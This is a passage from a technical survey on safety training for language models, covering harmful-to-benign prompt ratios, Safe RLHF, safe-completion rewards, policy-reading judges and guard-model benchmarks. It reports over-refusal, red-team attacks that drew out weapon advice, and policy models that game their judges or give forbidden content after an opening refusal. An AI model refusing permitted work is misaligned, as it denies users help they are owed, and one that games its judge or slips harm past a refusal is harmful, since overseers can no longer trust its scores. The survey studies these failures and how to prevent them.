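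Borderline prompts don't replace ordinary ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* takes only 10% of its harmless prompts from OR-Bench. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes all of its harmless prompts from that dataset, but its goal was only to prevent over-refusal, not to make the model more helpful. A developer who also wants a more helpful model needs ordinary requests somewhere in the training, even if not in the safety set.

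### Changing the mix as the model improves

A fixed set of harmful prompts becomes less useful once the model handles most of them, so Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) changed the mix between rounds in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model in three successive rounds, with four kinds of prompts: prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it still failed, and attacks the researchers wrote themselves.

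The researchers added attacks to the mix in the second round, because by then the model was handling most of the public safety prompts. They looked for weaknesses in the latest version of the model and added prompts that exposed them. In one case, the model declined to name an ideal murder weapon, then discussed which knives and guns would suit the purpose.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on Dai and colleagues' test set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They credit the attacks with part of the improvement. But they also set a stricter safety limit after the first round and don't report a run that kept the original prompt mix, so the size of the attacks' effect is unclear.

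Safe RLHF scores every answer with both a helpfulness model and a cost model, which measures harm, instead of routing prompts to different rewards. It raises the weight on cost whenever the average cost is above a limit, so the mix of prompts still affects training. Suppose the cost averages 2 on attacks and −6 on ordinary questions, and the limit is −3, as in the paper's last two rounds. If a quarter of the prompts are attacks, the average cost is −4 and the weight on cost falls. If half are attacks, the average is −2 and the weight rises, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

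Some newer methods, mostly for fine-tuning, choose individual prompts or examples instead of changing the ratio. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) selects them based on the model's own answers. For harmless prompts that look like attacks, the researchers sample four answers, keep the prompt if at least one isn't a refusal, and use that answer as the training example. Their 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its answers, and 91% of the prompts were kept.

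The model refused 9% of the prompts all four times, and those prompts account for about half of all its refusals. If the refusals had been spread evenly across prompts, the model would have refused only about 0.1% of them all four times. The filter removes the prompts where over-refusal is worst. Reinforcement learning would work poorly on those prompts even without the filter, because there would be no good answer to reinforce. Using easier prompts of the same kind, or first training the model on a few example answers, might help.

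*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) studies which safety examples to add when fine-tuning a model on other data. With no safety examples, the model's answers had an average harmfulness score of 2.37. Adding 150 random examples lowered it to 1.48. Adding 150 examples that covered many harm categories and favoured refusals lowered it to 1.19, a reduction about a third larger at the same ratio of safety examples to other data.

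No published recipe seems to adjust the ratio of harmful to benign prompts automatically during reinforcement learning, though this would be fairly easy to try. A program could measure violations and over-refusals on separate test prompts every hundred steps, then draw more training prompts from whichever category was doing worse. The test prompts would have to stay the same, or the program would have the same problem as the average cost in *Safe RLHF*.

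### What ratios do recent recipes use?

| Recipe | Method | Harmful to harmless | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1:9 to 9:1 | Half ordinary, half borderline |
| *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* | Reinforcement learning | 1:1 | 10% borderline |
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* | Reinforcement learning | 1:1 | All borderline |
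| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reinforcement learning | 5:1 | Not specified here |

The ratios in the table aren't directly comparable, because safety prompts make up different shares of each training run. The 5:1 ratio in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is less extreme than it looks, because safety prompts make up only 5% of Beam's reinforcement learning. Harmful prompts are therefore about 4% of the total and harmless safety prompts about 1%, and the rest is other tasks such as coding. Kim and colleagues' runs had no such tasks, so even their mildest mix had more than twice Beam's overall share of harmful prompts. The coding tasks probably help Beam stay useful, but they can't teach it much about borderline requests.

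Some ratios are also experimental controls. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) fine-tunes models on two benign prompts for every harmful one, and keeps that ratio fixed to compare ways of choosing the harmful prompts. The even splits in the table may not have been chosen because they work best either, since *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* adapted its 2,000 prompts from Kim and colleagues' set. The use of 1:1 in several papers is therefore weak evidence that it is the best ratio.

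### Does a good ratio carry over to another model?

The direction of the effect probably holds across training setups. Kim and colleagues and OpenAI used different models, rewards and algorithms, and both found that a larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more often. Several independent experiments also found that borderline prompts help.

A specific ratio is much less likely to carry over to a model of a different size. Reflection AI used the same safety data and recipe for a 100-billion-parameter model and for the 501-billion-parameter Beam, and the larger model's over-refusal rate was 48.7% lower. A larger model may be better at telling similar prompts apart, so it could perhaps be trained on a higher share of harmful prompts without refusing too many benign ones. If so, a ratio that suits a 1.5-billion-parameter model could leave a large model less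 safe than a higher harmful share would.

The right mix also depends on the starting model's behavior. A model that already refuses too much needs more benign prompts than one that answers everything. Reward scales also change the balance between categories, unless the algorithm standardizes them, and harder attacks increase the influence of harmful prompts on training.

A developer can test several ratios on a small model with little compute. Each of Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took 5 to 10 hours on four workstation GPUs, so comparing five ratios would take a few days at most. For a large model, it makes sense to start from the small model's best ratio and try one ratio on either side of it. Recording how many groups in each category contribute to the updates would show whether a disappointing result comes from the ratio or from harmful prompts that have become too easy.

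## Can a single judge that reads the written policy replace routing?

A judge that reads the written policy can remove the need to choose between reward models, but the developer still has to sort the prompts. The judge gets the prompt, the answer and the relevant rules, and scores how well the answer follows those rules. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance whether a prompt calls for a refusal, because the judge scores refusals, partial answers and full answers against the same rules.

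The idea of a judge that reads written rules goes back at least to Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules in plain language and trained a reward model to read a rule and a conversation and estimate whether Sparrow had broken the rule. OpenAI later developed deliberative alignment and used it for its o1 and o3 models. In this method, a reasoning model answers prompts that include the relevant rules, and a judge that also has the rules discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn the rules. A judge with the rules also scores answers during reinforcement learning.

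### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues changed what this kind of training rewards. Instead of checking whether the model was right to comply or refuse, safe-completion training gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

r = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully follows the rules and 0 if it clearly or severely breaks them, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h can be high because the answer does what the user asked or because it serves the user's wider interests, for example by clearly explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Both reward models take the prompt and the final answer as input.

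Suppose a user wants to get into an email account but has neither the password nor the phone number linked to it. The owner might ask this, and so might a jealous ex-partner. With invented scores, four possible answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for getting around the provider's identity checks | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Overview of official account recovery and the proof it requires | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
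| "I can't help with that." | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Refusal that gives a reason and suggests contacting the provider | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The overview wins, although no label marked the prompt as deserving limited help. If the user had said the account belonged to an ex-partner, the judge might have cut the overview's safety score to 0.4. That would lower its reward to 0.28, and the refusal with a suggestion would win.

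Multiplying is better than averaging here. An average would give the detailed steps and the bare refusal the same reward, 0.525. But multiplying also penalises a useless answer almost as heavily as a dangerous one. In the table, the detailed steps still earn more reward than the bare refusal, and would unless their safety score fell below about 0.05. If the model wrote only those two kinds of answer, training would favour the dangerous one. OpenAI's fine-tuning stage helps prevent this by first teaching the model to give limited help and to refuse with alternatives.

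Because safety scores can fall between 0 and 1, a very helpful answer can earn a higher reward despite a small violation. If the judge considered the detailed steps a minor violation and gave them 0.8 for safety, their reward would be 0.76, more than the overview's.

The product should also keep harmful prompts useful for longer under GRPO, because a considerate refusal gets a higher helpfulness score than a bare one even when every answer in the group is perfectly safe.

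### What did OpenAI find?

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A reasoning model graded every answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The controlled comparison used the matched pair of models described earlier, and the production comparison set o3 against GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe-completions. The table shows how the results changed with safe-completion training:

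| Apparent intent | Controlled: safety | Controlled: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The controlled comparison is better evidence about the method than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 is also newer and more capable. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and a safe alternative up to a 3. Safety fell slightly under the new method on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures are probably mild, because the unsafe answers of models trained with safe-completions were generally less severe.

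The most detailed analysis of severity used 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, and the new method raised helpfulness by about half a point. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The automatic safety grades would miss any gap in OpenAI's own rules, because the grader and the reward both applied those rules. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the rules provide a partial check. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. In the controlled comparison, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with the new method.

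The experiment changed what earned the reward, from choosing correctly between complying and refusing to giving a safe and helpful answer. Refusal training in the style of deliberative alignment also uses a judge that has the rules, and both methods start from categorized prompts, so none of this compares a judge with a router. A developer with a router could use the same product of two scores as the reward on any route.

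### What routing remains?

In safe-completion training, every prompt has a safety category, such as privacy or erotic content, and the category determines which rules the judge reads. OpenAI also uses the safe-completion reward only on safety-related prompts. The pipeline must therefore still identify which prompts are safety-related and which rules apply to each.

A sorting mistake now gives the judge the wrong rules, which is often less harmful than using the wrong reward. The earlier question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix can teach the model to refuse if a router sends it to the wrong reward. If OpenAI's pipeline misclassifies the question as erotic content, the judge gives a useful answer the top safety score because nothing in it is erotic. The helpfulness score then ranks that answer above a refusal, so the mistake does no harm.

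But if the pipeline files a request for a stranger's home address under erotic content, the judge finds nothing erotic in the address, and the model earns a high reward for supplying it. Giving the judge the wrong rules should mostly lead to missed violations, whereas applying the wrong reward can also teach over-refusal. This assumes that the judge applies only the rules it gets. A judge that also used its own sense of what is harmful might flag the address, but it would then sometimes overrule the developer's policy.

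The developer could give the judge every rule at once instead of choosing among them, but judges often make mistakes when applying several rules together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that classify content by reasoning about a policy the developer supplies. In OpenAI's accompanying technical report, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), each test item came with several policies, and a model had to get the verdict right under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of items, GPT-5 Thinking for 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, for 52.2%.

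Requiring a judge to be right on every policy is a strict test. A judge that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. But when its verdicts are used as a reward, a single false alarm could penalize a good answer.

A judge can also learn to choose which policies to read. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge the behaviour of agents. The model sees short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of those that seem relevant, and then gives its verdict. Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which it requested the right policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%, but also raised the average number of policies it requested from 1.9 to 3.2. A request counted as correct if it included the right policy, so some of the gain may come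 from requesting more policies.

It is sensible for a judge to request more policies, because an extra policy usually does less harm than a missing one. When the researchers enlarged the library from 10 policies to 50, the model found the right policy slightly less often (97.1%, down from 99.4%) but became slightly better at detecting unsafe behaviour. Selecting policies is still a form of routing, although the router chooses between texts instead of reward models and can read the whole interaction first.

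### Do judges follow the rules they are given?

Training a model to recognize common harms does little to teach it to apply unfamiliar rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a guard model for rules written by users and a test called DynaBench. In one experiment, training Qwen3-4B only on ordinary safety data raised its F1 score from 41.0% to 79.6% on an ordinary safety test but only from 26.7% to 33.3% on DynaBench.

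Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, compared more judges on two tests. One has 1,000 examples, mostly records of agents at work, each with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. The other is DynaBench, with 543 examples. About half of the examples in each test break a rule, so guessing would score about 50%:

| Judge | Correct on agent test | Correct on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, which has a fixed list of harms | 58.9% | 51.9% |
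| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did much better on the test that its own developers built, so a high score on one set of policies is weak evidence that a judge will do well on another. Qwen3Guard also received the policies, but it caught only about 2% of the violations on DynaBench.

GPT-5.2 did fairly well on both tests but erred in opposite directions. It wrongly flagged about 42% of the compliant examples in the agent test and missed a quarter of the violations on DynaBench. As a reward source, it would have discouraged permitted behaviour under the agent test's policies and let forbidden behaviour through under DynaBench's. A developer who rewrites the rules can't assume the judge will keep erring in the same direction.

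*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested more directly whether verdicts depend on the rules. It took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the judge changed its verdict to safe. DynaGuard did so in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B model and 82% for the same model when it reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to image guards, using images whose correct verdict changes with the policy.

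Suppose a developer drops a rule against discussing medicine doses. A judge that behaves like DynaGuard would often keep penalizing answers about doses, and the trained model would keep avoiding them, even though the policy now allows them. The developer could detect this by scoring the same answers under the old and new rules before training.

A classifier's verdict can be correct and still make a poor reward, because many classifiers output probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which hide the difference between a slight violation and a serious one. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that reads written rules and returns a graded score.

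The researchers had a language model write stricter and looser versions of the same rule, then kept a pair only if the stricter version caught at least 95% of what the looser one caught. Training on these pairs taught the reward model to adjust its score to the strictness of the rule. It reached an F1 score of 75.8% on DynaBench, and they report that language models trained with it balanced helpfulness and safety better than those trained with existing alternatives. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model conditioned on written rules can work inside the training loop.

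### What happens when a model trains against the judge?

Tests on fixed answers don't show how a judge will hold up in training, where the model keeps finding answers that score well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this with school maths problems, because a program can check whether the judge was right. Each judge saw the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows a 0.5-billion-parameter model before training and after 150 steps. The last column is the share of each judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers that it had lost by late in training:

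| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts | Ability to reject lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% to 30% | 60% to 88% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% to 21% | 59% to 94% | 85% |

Rewarding the model for correct answers left it at 32%, so this small model had little to gain from the training. But the drops to 9% and 25% suggest that the judges' mistakes did damage. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary error. The strongest judge accepted one in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model got everything right until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

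Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training lost less of that ability. Size did not predict this loss well across model families, since the three largest judges in the table lost 37%, 67% and 85%. All the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so a large judge that reasons may do much better. Still, a judge of policy compliance faces a similar problem, because an answer can look compliant when it isn't.

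In safety training, Lee and colleagues found less damage, provided that the reward took a suitable form. They propose checking a judge in four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold.
2. Compare its verdicts with human labels to see which way it errs.
3. During training, have two other judges, whose scores don't affect the reward, look for harmful answers that the first judge confidently passes.
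4. Near the end, have people read a sample.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the amount of harm that the judge confidently passes from the share of all remaining harm that it represents. When they used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. The share rose in most runs because training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, so a developer who tracked only the share would have thought that the judge was failing.

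When they turned Jev's probability into a pass or a fail, the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The models still resisted more attacks on a standard test than before training, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

The choice of the other judges matters too. In a run that used the guard model WildGuard as the reward, the rate of harmful answers that WildGuard passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% when measured with one judge, but showed no clear change with the other. Most of the additional harmful answers opened with a refusal and then gave the forbidden content.

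A stronger judge may not catch what the first one misses. Human annotators found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. These were hard cases, though, since the two annotators never independently agreed that any of the ten was harmful.

In these experiments, Jev answered a fixed question about harm rather than applying a developer's policy. The prompts' categories also determined the reward, so the experiments didn't test whether a judge could replace a router. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the checks whenever the judge changes, and repeating them when the policy changes would also make sense. Rescoring all 4,324 of their test answers with a new version of Jev cost $0.14.

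### Comparing the two designs

Routing usually takes less **compute** than a single judge. The developer labels each prompt once, and a small classifier or reward model can then score the answers. Safe-completion training needs two scores for each answer, and accurate judges tend to be large. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), models with 70 billion parameters or more judged compliance with over 88% accuracy but took 200 to 360 milliseconds per example. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were faster but only 61% to 69% accurate.

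The gap may be closing. A training run with Jev cost Lee and colleagues $1.60 to $2.20 for 76,800 answers, or two to three cents per thousand answers. The LPG guard replaces most of its written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text and runs about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size.

The judge's strongest advantage is in **changing the rules**. In March 2026, OpenAI released safety policies for teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. A developer can edit such a policy and apply it immediately, without collecting new labelled examples. A router with fine categories, like those in OpenAI's behaviour policy, can also be easy to change. With either design, the developer must retrain the language model before its behaviour changes.

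The judge is flexible but can be less accurate than a trained classifier. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. If a harm is well defined and its rules rarely change, it may be better to route those prompts to such a classifier.

**Shared failures** are a larger risk with a single judge, because one blind spot can affect every category. Separate reward sources can limit the damage, but routing adds a prompt classifier that can also fail. The reward sources may not be very independent either, because different guard models often miss the same answers. With either design, it seems prudent to monitor training with a judge from a different model family.

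**Auditing** is simpler in some ways with a router. A reviewer can look up a prompt's category and see which reward source scored the answer, but an ordinary reward model gives only a number, without a reason. A judge can name the rule that an answer broke, which helps a developer find badly written rules, but it doesn't always name the right one. On the agent test, AdaGuard 8B identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 52.7%. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can misstate the policy it is applying, so a reviewer should check the explanation against the policy.

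A developer can also combine the two designs. A judge that scores both safety and helpfulness is most useful on borderline prompts, where a label of "comply" or "refuse" is least reliable. Prompts written to be harmless can keep their labels and go to a helpfulness reward.
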